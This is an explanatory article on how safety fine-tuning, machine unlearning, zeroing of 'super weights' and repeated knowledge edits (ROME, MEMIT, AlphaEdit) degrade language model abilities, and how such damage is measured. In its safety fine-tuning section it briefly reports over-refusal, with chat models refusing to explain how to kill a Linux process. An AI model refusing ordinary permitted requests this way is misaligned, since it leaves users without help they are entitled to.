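# How much of a language model safety fine-tuning and unlearning can change before capability degrades

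## What a weight update changes and how the damage is measured

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its output depends on its weights (or parameters), billions of numbers set during training. Developers first train a model to predict ordinary text, then adjust the same weights for narrower purposes. Safety fine-tuning trains the model to decline dangerous requests and behave acceptably in conversation. Machine unlearning aims to remove particular content, such as private records, copyrighted books or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, without changing anything else.

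Safety fine-tuning and unlearning can both damage abilities that the developers meant to keep. The weights involved in an unwanted answer also contribute to grammar, arithmetic and recall, so an update aimed at one behaviour can weaken others, and a bad enough update leaves a model that produces only repeated words. How much developers can change a model before its abilities degrade depends on the unit of measurement. Researchers measure the number of layers they touch, the number of weights that change, the size of the change, the number of independent directions in it, or the shift in the model's outputs. An update can be small in one of these units and large in another.

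### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer starts by looking up a vector for each token, which in Llama-3-8B, an open model that Meta released in April 2024, is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model, and a final matrix turns the result into probabilities for the next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. Each layer adds to it and never replaces it. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes

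h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it scores the relevance of every earlier token, averages the earlier tokens' vectors weighted by those scores, and adds the result to the stream. It uses four matrices (query, key, value and output). The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes MLPs as often transforming features and retrieving facts, which is one reason people who want to edit or remove knowledge often start there.

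In Llama models the MLP has three large matrices. The gate and up-projections each turn the 4,096 numbers of the stream into 14,336. The model passes the gate's output through a smooth non-linear function σ, multiplies it entry by entry with the output of the up-projection, and the down-projection brings the product back to 4,096 numbers, ready to join the stream:

MLP(x) = Down · ( σ(Gate · x) ⊙ (Up · x) ).

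Each of the 14,336 intermediate values is the activation of one "neuron". Each column of the down-projection is the vector that one neuron adds to the stream, scaled by that neuron's activation (*From Detection to Refusal*, 2026). Changing a column therefore has no effect on tokens where its neuron's activation is zero, but may have a large effect where the neuron is strongly active.

The model stores its weights permanently but computes its activations afresh for every token. A weight edit is any lasting change to the weights, whether by training or by formula. An activation edit, or steering, changes the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights as they are. Weight edits also affect activations. An edit in layer 5, for example, changes what that layer adds to the residual stream, which layers 6 to 32 all take as input.

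### Counting the weights of Llama-3-8B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers, a model dimension of 4,096, an MLP dimension of 14,336, and 32 attention heads that share 8 sets of keys and values, so the key and value matrices are each a quarter of the size of the query matrix. The configuration file, which Hugging Face hosts a copy of, shows that the vocabulary has exactly 128,256 tokens and that its input and output matrices are separate. Multiplying these dimensions gives the following.

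| Part | Weights | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| One down-projection (14,336 × 4,096) | 58,720,256 | 0.73% |
| The three MLP projections of one layer | 176,160,768 | 2.19% |
| The attention matrices of one layer | 41,943,040 | 0.52% |
| One whole layer | 218,112,000 | 2.72% |
| All 32 down-projections | 1,879,048,192 | 23.4% |
| Input and output vocabulary matrices | 1,050,673,152 | 13.1% |
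| Whole model | 8,030,261,248 | 100% |

The MLPs across all layers have about 5.64 billion weights (also the figure in lecture slides from Tsinghua University), or 70% of the model. An edit to a single matrix in one layer can still change tens of millions of weights, while a hundred weights are about one in 80 million of the model's total.

### What safety fine-tuning and unlearning try to achieve

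*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, divides the training that follows pretraining into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers by raising the probability of each token in them. Preference tuning uses judgments about which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards has the model produce its own answers and trains it on scores from a program that checks them, for example by testing whether a sum is right. Preference tuning often uses RL too, but the scores come from a second model trained on human judgments.

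Safety fine-tuning applies these methods to refusals and conduct. Meta trained the chat versions of Llama 3 with SFT and RL from human feedback for both helpfulness and safety, and says in the model card that some trade-off between helpfulness and alignment is probably unavoidable. The familiar failure is over-refusal. Lambert recalls chat models from 2023 that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, apparently because of the word "kill". Fine-tuning may have left such a model's knowledge of Linux intact.

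Unlearning has a stricter ideal. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define exact unlearning by comparison with retraining: the updated model should follow the same distribution as one trained from scratch without the forget data, the texts whose influence someone wants gone. Retraining a large model for every request costs too much. For a hazardous capability it may not even be possible to say which documents the model got it from. Most methods therefore start from the existing weights θ and optimise a compromise, which *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) writes in its usual form:

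minimise over θ: F(θ) + λ · R(θ).

F is the forget loss, averaged over the forget data, and it falls as the model gets worse on that data. R is the retain loss, averaged over the retain data, which are texts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same, and it rises if the model gets worse on them. The positive number λ sets the weight of R relative to F. *Causal Routing* treats the choice of these losses as independent of the scope of the intervention (which parts of the model the optimiser may change). One can run the same objective on a single layer or on all of them.

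The simplest choice for F is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, which is known as gradient ascent. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit as the probability approaches zero, so the optimiser can always lower F further. If λ is small or the run is long, it will do so at the expense of everything else. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) limits this by comparing the model with a frozen copy of the original. Its gradient on a forget answer starts as strong as that of gradient ascent and weakens as the answer becomes less likely than it was under the original. Other methods target the model's activations on forget data instead of its output probabilities.

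*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) describes the two common versions of R. One keeps training the model on the correct retain answers, and the other holds its next-token probabilities close to the original model's. Either way, R protects only what the retain data cover. If these are encyclopedia articles, nothing in the objective refers directly to Python or Portuguese, and whether those abilities survive depends on how much they use the same weights. Xu and colleagues therefore ask for separate evidence on efficacy (whether the target is gone, a test that a model producing gibberish can easily pass), specificity (whether unrelated information is intact) and utility (whether the retained abilities still work).

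### Measures of an update

Let W be one of the model's weight matrices before an update and ΔW the change the update makes to it. The coarsest measure of an update is the number of layers in which any weight changed. This number does not reflect how many weights changed in each layer or by how much.

The number of parameters an optimiser adjusts can differ from the number of weights whose stored values change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular and efficient form of fine-tuning, freezes a weight matrix W, trains two thin matrices, and adds their product to W. In its narrowest form (rank 1), on one down-projection of Llama-3-8B, the optimiser adjusts 4,096 + 14,336 = 18,432 numbers, yet their product can alter all 58.7 million weights of the matrix. Fewer weights may also change than the optimiser adjusts, since low-precision storage can round a small adjustment away.

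The update norm measures the size of the weight change ΔW. It is the square root of the sum of ΔW's squared entries (the Frobenius norm). This number is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the original weights W, so *GRRR* (2026), a study of the geometry of post-training, divides it by the Frobenius norm of W.

Any weight update ΔW splits into independent directions, each of which turns one input pattern into one output pattern with a strength called its singular value. Rank counts the directions whose strength is not zero. Stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest square, so weak directions hardly count. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) explains why the two can differ for the same matrix: a few strong directions with a long tail of weak ones give a high rank and a low stable rank. Multiplying ΔW by a thousand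 changes neither measure, because neither depends on the update's size. The paper also gives the stable rank expected from pure noise, which is mn/(√m + √n)² for a random m × n matrix. For a Llama-3-8B down-projection, this is about 1,740 out of a possible 4,096.

Four possible changes to a 4×4 matrix W show how the measures can give different results. W has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is 2.

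| Change to W | Changed weights | Norm of the change | Rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.01 to every entry | 16 of 16 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 1 to the top-left entry | 1 of 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 0.01 to each diagonal entry | 4 of 16 | 0.02 | 4 | 4 |
| Add 1 to the top-left entry and 0.01 to the rest of the diagonal | 4 of 16 | 1.0001 | 4 | 1.0003 |

Adding 0.01 to every entry of W changes every weight, but the norm of the change is 2% of the norm of W. Adding 1 to the corner entry changes a single weight, but the norm of that change is 25 times as large. Adding 0.01 along the diagonal gives the smallest change by norm, yet that change has the highest rank possible for a matrix of this shape.

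The effect on the output also depends on the input, so these figures can't determine it. The change in the corner doubles the output for the input (1, 0, 0, 0) and makes no difference for (0, 1, 0, 0). The change to all sixteen weights has no effect on (1, −1, 0, 0), because its contributions cancel. In a real model the inputs are activations, and an update does harm only through the activations that reach the changed weights.

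KL divergence looks past the weights and compares the output probabilities directly. For two distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

summed over the possible outputs x; it is zero when the two are identical. Suppose the original model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the updated model gives each 0.5. With the original as P, the divergence is 0.37; with the updated model as P, it is 0.51. So the order matters, and so do the prompts. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, put the original first and average over prompts from the new task, whereas, according to Lambert, RL training usually puts the updated model first and averages over text that this model has generated. Figures from the two conventions are not interchangeable.

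Unlike the weight-based measures, KL divergence puts a guaranteed limit on how much test scores can change. *TMS* (2026) proves that if each answer earns a score between 0 and 1, an update can shift the average score by no more than twice the square root of half the KL divergence. A divergence of 0.02 allows a shift of at most 20 percentage points, but at 0.5 the limit reaches 100 points and no longer constrains the score. The limit applies only to the prompts used to measure the divergence. A high divergence does not imply a change in score, because a model can reword all its answers and still score the same.

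### Measures of damage

Perplexity is the check that needs the least compute. Researchers record the probability that the model gives to each actual next token in a human-written text, average the negative logarithms and exponentiate. A perplexity of 10 means that the model does as badly, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. A sharp rise is a good sign of collapse, the sudden loss of coherent output and of nearly all abilities. The average can hide smaller harm. If an update makes one token in every thousand a hundred times less likely, perplexity rises by less than half a percent, though those tokens may be the names and figures that carry the facts. Perplexity can also rise harmlessly, as when a model tuned for conversation becomes a little worse at predicting encyclopedia prose. It also doesn't test how the model continues from its own mistakes, because the model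 predicts each token from the existing text.

In a fluency test, the model writes text, and people, a program or another language model check it for signs of breakdown. Lambert's signs of training gone wrong include repeated text, sudden switches between languages, floods of special characters, and mathematical working that is easy to follow but reaches a badly wrong answer. A fluency score would detect the first three but not the wrong answer.

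Most researchers check knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test over 57 subjects with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. One way to mark it is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D. This needs only one token, so the score can miss damage that would show up in a written answer. Marking a generated answer is closer to ordinary use, but a model that knows the answer gets no credit if it has lost the expected format. Lambert warns that scores can plummet for this reason alone. Damage can also be hard to see in the average over subjects. If unlearning reduced one subject from 70% to 25% and spared the other 56, the mean would fall by only 0.8 points, and that subject may be the one closest to the forget data, where harm was most likely.

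Reasoning and coding tests can detect damage too small to show up on MMLU, because their answers take many steps and slight damage adds up. GSM8K consists of school mathematics word problems, MATH of competition problems, and HumanEval of short programming tasks graded by running the code. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a hundred steps without error only 37% of the time. Some of these tests are short, which makes their scores noisy. HumanEval has 164 problems, so each is worth 0.6 points, and chance alone can move a score by several points. The tests are also narrow, so a good score does not show whether a model has lost its Portuguese or now refuses to discuss Linux processes. Developers who worry about either have to test for it separately.

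## Changing a handful of weights

Setting a single weight to zero can severely degrade a language model that has nearly seven billion weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) zeroed one weight in an early down-projection matrix of Llama-7B, which Meta released in 2023. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy over seven tests fell from 70% to 35%. When they kept that weight and zeroed 7,000 other outlier weights, some of them larger, perplexity rose only to 6.08 and accuracy fell by one percentage point.

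They called the entry a super weight. Each model they examined had between one and six super weights, always in a down-projection and nearly always in an early layer.

### Activation spikes

Each output of a down-projection is a sum of thousands of products, one for each neuron:

output_j = Σ_k W_jk · x_k.

Normally no single term in the sum matters much, but if one input x_k and the weight W_jk that multiplies it are both far larger than the rest, their product determines the output. Yu and colleagues therefore ran one prompt through the model and recorded the largest input and output values of every down-projection. Where both spike in the same layer, the input spike's position gives the weight's column k and the output spike's position gives its row j. They zeroed that weight and repeated the search until the large spikes were gone.

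The output spike then travels through almost the whole model, because layers only add to the residual stream. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced this in Llama-2-7B. The second layer's MLP, where Yu and colleagues had found that model's super weight, adds enormous values to a few entries of the stream for the first token of nearly any text and for some full stops and line breaks. Later layers add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to those entries, so the spike persists until the 31st of the 32 layers cancels it.

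The spike affects the layers in between through normalisation, a step omitted from the simplified formulas given earlier. The model rescales the token's vector to a fixed length before each attention part and each MLP. When a few entries are enormous, rescaling shrinks all the others to almost nothing, so the result is nearly the same vector whatever the text. Many attention heads direct their surplus attention to this nearly constant vector by default.

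Zeroing the super weight of Llama-7B shrank its spike by 75%. This matters because later layers were trained with a constant vector, and shrinking one of its large entries changes its direction after rescaling. For example, if a vector's only large entries are 1,000 and 400, rescaling it to length 2 turns them into 1.86 and 0.74. If the first entry shrinks to 250, they become 1.06 and 1.70.

Losing the spike accounts for only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the spike by hand, they recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, and perplexity stayed above 700. The weight also acts on every other token. Without it, the model gave very common words more probability. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9%.

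Ordinary post-training seems to leave super weights where they are. Yu and colleagues found them at the same coordinates in the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B as in the base models. A different architecture might avoid them. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that adding a second normalisation after each attention part and MLP cut the largest spike from 3,818 to 520, while perplexity improved slightly. They didn't test whether these models still have a super weight.

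### Removing super weights from ten models

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, first checked whether one prompt is enough to find these weights. In OLMo-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, nine positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples, and the next most frequent position did so in 63%. They then zeroed weights in ten models. For five, they used spike-based coordinates from the earlier work. For the other five, they chose the largest-magnitude entries in the down-projection matrices. Their main test, ARC-Easy, consists of school science questions, mostly with four options, so chance is again about 25%.

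| Model | Weights zeroed | Selected by | Perplexity | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | spikes | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | spikes | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | spikes | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | spikes | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | spikes | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | magnitude | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
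| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | magnitude | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | magnitude | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | magnitude | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | magnitude | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

OLMo-1B's perplexity rose 3,663-fold, and its accuracy fell almost to chance. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose by an even larger factor, about 4,400, but the model kept nearly three quarters of its margin over chance on ARC-Easy. Someone who checked only that score would have thought the model was somewhat worse, although it could barely predict text.

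The scoring method explains how both can be true. Subramanian and colleagues counted the option with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer, so the model scores a point whenever the right option ranks first, even if all four have become thousands of times less likely. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a study of compressed models, separates recognising an answer among given options from producing it unaided, and proposes measuring the loss in each. The score may also be high because the later experiment removed only two super weights, while Yu and colleagues list four for OLMo-7B.

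Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, saw the same gap in a mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. With three of its weights removed, the model stayed above chance on MMLU, scored by comparing the letters A to D, but wrote strings of asterisks and repeated words when sampled at an unusually random setting. At normal settings it often failed differently, by ending its message immediately. It was the only mixture-of-experts model in Wesel's small sample to break down in this way, so the weakness may be less common in that design, which many leading models use.

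The lower half of the table mainly shows that a weight's magnitude is a poor guide to its importance. The largest weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B (about 1.20) exceed those of OLMo-1B (0.83), but removing the Qwen weights had no effect, presumably because their inputs are small. Subramanian and colleagues take these results as evidence that super weights are not universal, but they changed the selection method along with the models, so the difference from the upper half could come from either.

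There is also evidence that zeroing a few activations can break several of these models. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) selected the activations that responded most strongly to noise in the input. Zeroing four of them raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 18 to about 1.6 million, but zeroing any three of those four raised it to 25 at most. If weights can compensate for each other in the same way, zeroing two at a time would miss them. Because the study edited activations rather than weights, it doesn't prove that a few individual weights are critical in these models, only that the magnitude test can't rule it out.

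### Training only the most important weights

A developer who wants a small, targeted update might hope to adjust the most influential weights rather than remove them. Subramanian and colleagues tried this on the two OLMo models. They trained only the selected weights, using three passes over 2,251 ARC-Easy questions, and tested on separate questions. In further runs, they also trained the immediate neighbours of each selected weight in its matrix. For comparison, they trained random positions in the same down-projections, and used LoRA, which developers also use for safety training.

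| What they trained | Trained parameters | Share of OLMo-1B | OLMo-1B accuracy | OLMo-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0 | 0 | 60.65% | 73.3% |
| Top 100 weights | 100 | 0.0000078% | 25.30% | 26.3% |
| Top 4,096 weights | 4,096 | 0.00032% | 26.30% | 26.1% |
| Top 4,096 and their neighbours | 36,864 | 0.0029% | 25.59% | 26.1% |
| Random positions | 4,096 | 0.00032% | 64.18% | not tested |
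| LoRA on the down-projections | 1.31 million | 0.10% | 68.77% | not tested |
| LoRA on attention | 2.1 million | 0.16% | 66.88% | 77.3% |

Training only 100 of OLMo-1B's 1.28 billion weights reduced the model to guessing on the task it was being trained for. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights for the same number of steps left it slightly better than before.

The 0.16% figure for LoRA counts only trained parameters, but LoRA changes about 268 million weights (four attention matrices of 2,048 × 2,048 in each of 16 layers), or 21% of the model. LoRA's advantage over random positions is less certain than it appears in the table. Over ten further runs with different random seeds, LoRA averaged 62.9% on OLMo-1B, below the single random-position run. On OLMo-7B, the ten-run average was 66.05%, worse than no training. The single runs in the table lie so far outside the spread of these repeats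 that the two sets probably differed in more than the seed. The collapse to chance is much larger than any of these discrepancies.

### Is lack of coordination the cause?

Subramanian and colleagues attribute the collapse to changing the selected weights while the rest of their rows and columns stay fixed, which breaks relationships that the model learned in pretraining. They argue that LoRA avoids this because its two thin matrices coordinate the changes across a whole layer.

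Their own control counts against this as a full explanation. Training 4,096 random positions that were just as isolated worked, so isolation alone evidently does little harm. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, had already trained scattered random weights in the attention matrices of three older models. Training 0.001% of the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model gave an average of 75.2% over 11 tasks, compared with 75.8% for training all the weights.

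A repair experiment on OLMo-1B suggests a narrower version of the idea. *Superweight Surgery*, an independent replication run on a laptop, zeroed one super weight, which raised perplexity from 17.4 to 2,884. It then trained only the matrix row containing that weight to reproduce the original model's outputs. After 400 steps, perplexity had fallen to 25.2, recovering about 93% of the lost performance measured in log-probability. The repair relied on tens of the row's 8,192 entries, and keeping only the 16 largest changes made the repair much worse. Spreading the change across some entries therefore helped, but changing one row was enough, without coordinated changes across the layer. The change to the row was nearly three times as large in norm as the original row, so a large change near a super weight need not be harmful if it points in the right direction.

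Subramanian and colleagues add a feedback effect to explain why only the top weights collapse, in which large activations produce large gradients and hence large, destabilising updates. Their theory predicts that, at typical activation sizes, the loss should curve roughly 25 to 100 times more sharply at these weights than elsewhere. When they measured this in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the median ratio of a candidate weight's curvature to a random weight's was 0.86, so the typical candidate was no more sensitive than a random weight. A few candidates had much higher ratios, up to 74.5.

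The learning rate is a simpler possible explanation for the fall to 25%. They used 0.0001 for every method and report no other setting. Their optimiser, AdamW, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of its gradient. Over about 420 steps, a weight can therefore drift by around 0.04, which is a fifth of the average super weight. This drift does more damage at a super weight than at a random position, because it multiplies a spike instead of an ordinary activation and the resulting error passes through almost every later layer. Xu and Zhang found that the best learning rate depends heavily on which weights are trained, and rises as high as 0.1 for very sparse random sets. Too high a rate could explain the fall, but too low a rate couldn't, because it would leave the model close to its original 60.65%. Repeating the run at a tenth or a hundredth of the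 rate would test this.

It is also unclear which weights they trained. They describe them as the top positions by magnitude when explaining the method, but as the spike-based coordinates when discussing limitations. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, and the check on 1,000 samples found 58 spike positions in total, so most of a set of 4,096 must be something else, presumably weights that are merely large. Nobody in these studies trained the two known super weights alone.

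All the training runs used small models from one family, and the random-position control was a single run on the smaller model. Xu and Zhang found that larger models tolerated sparser training better, so the OLMo results may not carry over to them. But large models can still be fragile, since Qin and colleagues broke a 72-billion-parameter model by zeroing three activations. The only accuracy reported for the random-position run, 64.18%, is on the task it trained for, so it does not establish that the model's other abilities survived.

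### Limits of the form "at most x% of weights"

*AutoAssumption* (2026) compares methods for deleting half of Llama-7B's weights. The better methods raise perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.68 to about 7, and deletion by magnitude raises it to 17.26. Deleting only the one super weight raises it to 1,211. If a limit on the percentage of weights changed allows any edit at all, it therefore allows one that destroys the model. A limit strict enough to exclude a single weight would also forbid deleting billions of weights in ways that do modest harm.

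Fixing the number of weights trained doesn't help either, since training 4,096 weights gave 26% or 64% depending on their position. A limit would at least have to exempt the weights that activation spikes identify, and its definition would have to say whether it applies to trained parameters or changed weights, since the two counts differ by a factor of 128 for LoRA on OLMo-1B. Training methods also differ in how they change the weight matrices. Reinforcement learning, for example, tends to avoid their principal directions. Changing the same percentage of weights can therefore carry a different risk under each method.

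## Editing facts one after another until the model collapses

Model editing, or knowledge editing, replaces individual facts in a trained model, such as the name of a company's director, by changing a few weight matrices. It takes seconds and needs no retraining. A single edit has a very low rank and usually a small norm, and it rarely does noticeable harm to other abilities. But facts go out of date, so a model in long use would need thousands of edits, each made on top of the last. Repeated unlearning requests would also require many successive changes to the same model.

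The number of changed weights usually rises along with the rank and norm of the total change, but this isn't so in a long series of edits. Editing methods change the same matrices each time, so the number of changed weights stays almost constant after the first edit, while the rank and norm keep growing. On Llama-3-8B, researchers usually edit the down-projections of layers 4 to 8, which hold 294 million weights, or 3.7% of the model, whether they edit one fact or ten thousand. The share of weights changed therefore can't explain why damage grows as edits accumulate.

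### How ROME and MEMIT insert a fact

Most later work builds on ROME and MEMIT, two methods that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. Both treat a down-projection matrix W as a lookup table. Its input, the list of neuron activations, is the key k, and its output v = Wk is the value stored under that key.

*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) explains the procedure with the false claim that the capital of Malaysia is Singapore. A program runs the prompt "The capital of Malaysia is" and records the key at the last token of "Malaysia". Gradient descent then searches for a new value, v_new, that makes the model answer "Singapore" when it replaces the down-projection's output at that token. During the search, the program puts random text before the prompt so that the value also works in other contexts. The weights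 stay fixed until the last step, when a formula changes W so that the old key retrieves the new value.

ROME does this in a single layer, which its inventors chose by testing which activations matter for recalling a fact, though that test may not identify the best layer to edit. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (Gupta, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists ROME's targets as layer 17 of GPT-2 XL and layer 5 of GPT-J, two older open models with 1.5 and 6 billion weights. MEMIT spreads the change across layers 13 to 17 of GPT-2 XL and layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J.

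The two methods also differ in strictness. ROME requires the key to retrieve v_new exactly. MEMIT can insert many facts at once and accepts a compromise:

minimise over W′: λ · Σ ‖W′k₀ − Wk₀‖² + Σ ‖W′k − v_new‖².

The first sum covers keys k₀ from ordinary text, whose outputs should stay the same, and the second covers the facts to insert. These sums have the same roles as the retain and forget losses in unlearning.

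### The rank-one update and its side effects

ROME's formula is easiest to derive if all directions of the input count equally. Write v_old for the present output Wk. The change ΔW must satisfy ΔW·k = v_new − v_old and should otherwise be as small as possible. This fixes the dot product of each row of ΔW with k. The shortest vector with a given dot product points along k, because any part at right angles to k adds length and contributes nothing. Each row is therefore a multiple of kᵀ, and together the rows give

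ΔW = (v_new − v_old) kᵀ / (kᵀk).

This is one column multiplied by one row, so its rank is 1. For any other input x, the output changes by

ΔW·x = (v_new − v_old) · (kᵀx) / (kᵀk).

So the output for every input that overlaps with k moves in the same direction as the output for the edited fact, in proportion to the overlap. For example, let W be the 2×2 matrix that returns its input unchanged, and let the edit change the output for k = (3, 4) to (8, 4). Then v_new − v_old is (5, 0) and kᵀk is 25, so ΔW has a top row of (0.6, 0.8) and a bottom row of zeros. The inputs in this table all have length 5.

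| Input x | Overlap kᵀx / kᵀk | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), the edited key | 1 | (3, 4) | (8, 4) |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | (4, 3) | (8.8, 3) |
| (0, 5) | 0.8 | (0, 5) | (4, 5) |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | (5, 0) | (8, 0) |
| (4, −3) | 0 | (4, −3) | (4, −3) |

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the full formula, which replaces k in the row vector with C⁻¹k, where C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. This steers the change away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily, which reduces the interference but does not remove it.

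In a layer with thousands of neurons, unrelated keys overlap far less than in the example, but small overlaps add up. Suppose each of 10,000 edits overlaps 1% with some input. If the edits push the layer's output for that input in unrelated directions, their combined effect is about as large as one full edit. If they all push in the same direction, the effect is a hundred times as large.

### Gradual decline, then collapse

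Early tests of editing mostly checked a model after one or a few edits. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made many edits in a row to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, changing one fact at a time. The edits came from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false claims that contradict what models have learned. For ROME, they used four random samples of 1,000 claims. Roughly every ten edits, they also tested the model on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests. The tasks covered sentiment, paraphrases, logical inference and grammatical acceptability, and each had 200 questions with two possible answers.

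With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the model slowly forgot earlier edits and its GLUE scores drifted down. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, the model suddenly forgot the facts it had gained and failed all four tasks, and new edits stopped working.

A single edit caused each of these collapses. When Gupta and colleagues applied each "disabling" edit to a fresh copy of the model, that edit alone ruined it. Disabling edits changed the layer by 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ on average (the norm of the change divided by the number of neurons), about 400 times as much as the 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ for a normal edit. The range of 100 to 1,000 edits therefore mostly reflects when a disabling edit came up.

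Later work traced these cases to a flaw in ROME. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers found later in 2024 that editing fails because ROME uses two different versions of the key. If the formula divides by the product of two different vectors instead of kᵀk, the divisor can come close to zero and the update becomes enormous.

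MEMIT lasted longer than ROME. GPT-J collapsed after about 1,400 MEMIT edits, and until then it forgot only about a third as many earlier facts as it did with ROME. The edit that triggered the collapse did not collapse a fresh model, so the accumulated edits were the cause. GPT-J kept its GLUE scores for most of the series, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before it collapsed. Gupta and colleagues suggest that MEMIT was more stable because it spreads each edit over several layers. That may be right, but MEMIT also relaxes ROME's exact constraint, and the experiment did not test the two differences separately.

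Newer and larger models were more fragile. In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested edited models on mathematics problems, summarisation, question answering and inference. After 300 MEMIT edits, GPT-2 XL's scores had hardly changed, but Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B scored close to zero.

### Growth of the edited matrices

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to prevent interference by removing from each update every component that would act on a sample of keys worth preserving. In the example above, protecting the input (5, 0) requires the first column of ΔW to be zero. The smallest edit that still works then has a top row of (0, 1.25). The output for (5, 0) no longer moves, but the norm of the edit rises from 1 to 1.25, and the output for (0, 5) moves by 6.25 instead of 4. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that the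 protection is guaranteed only if the method knows the protected directions exactly. AlphaEdit estimates them from a limited sample, so some interference remains and builds up over repeated edits.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. The norms of the edited matrices rose with every update, reaching more than ten times their original values with MEMIT and roughly double with AlphaEdit.

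Matrices with larger norms add larger vectors to the residual stream. Before editing, layer 8 contributed about 1% of the combined norm of all layers' contributions. Its share rose to 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT, and the five layers that MEMIT edited accounted for 85% in total. Rescaling then shrinks the contributions of all other layers, as it does with activation spikes. This helps an edit succeed because the new fact overrides the rest of the model's computation, but it also suppresses computations that other tasks need.

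Growth in the norms of a model's weight matrices is not necessarily harmful on its own. Gupta, Fang and colleagues found that continued pretraining, full fine-tuning and LoRA fine-tuning also increase these norms in Llama-2-7B. They suspect that these models do not degrade because all their matrices grow together, whereas editing enlarges only a few.

### Explanations for the collapse

Why the decline is first slow and then sudden follows from a calculation by Liu and colleagues. A rank-one edit replaces the part of W that responds to k and leaves the rest alone, so the squared norm changes by a simple amount:

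‖W′‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖².

In the two-dimensional example, the squared norm of W rises from 2 to 2 + (80 − 25)/25 = 4.2. In real models, the search tends to find a v_new longer than v_old, and the gap between their squared lengths widens as W grows. Each edit thus multiplies the squared norm by a factor slightly above 1, so the norm grows exponentially. At a factor of 1.001, the norm would be 1.6 times its original value after 1,000 edits, 12 times after 5,000 and 148 times after 10,000.

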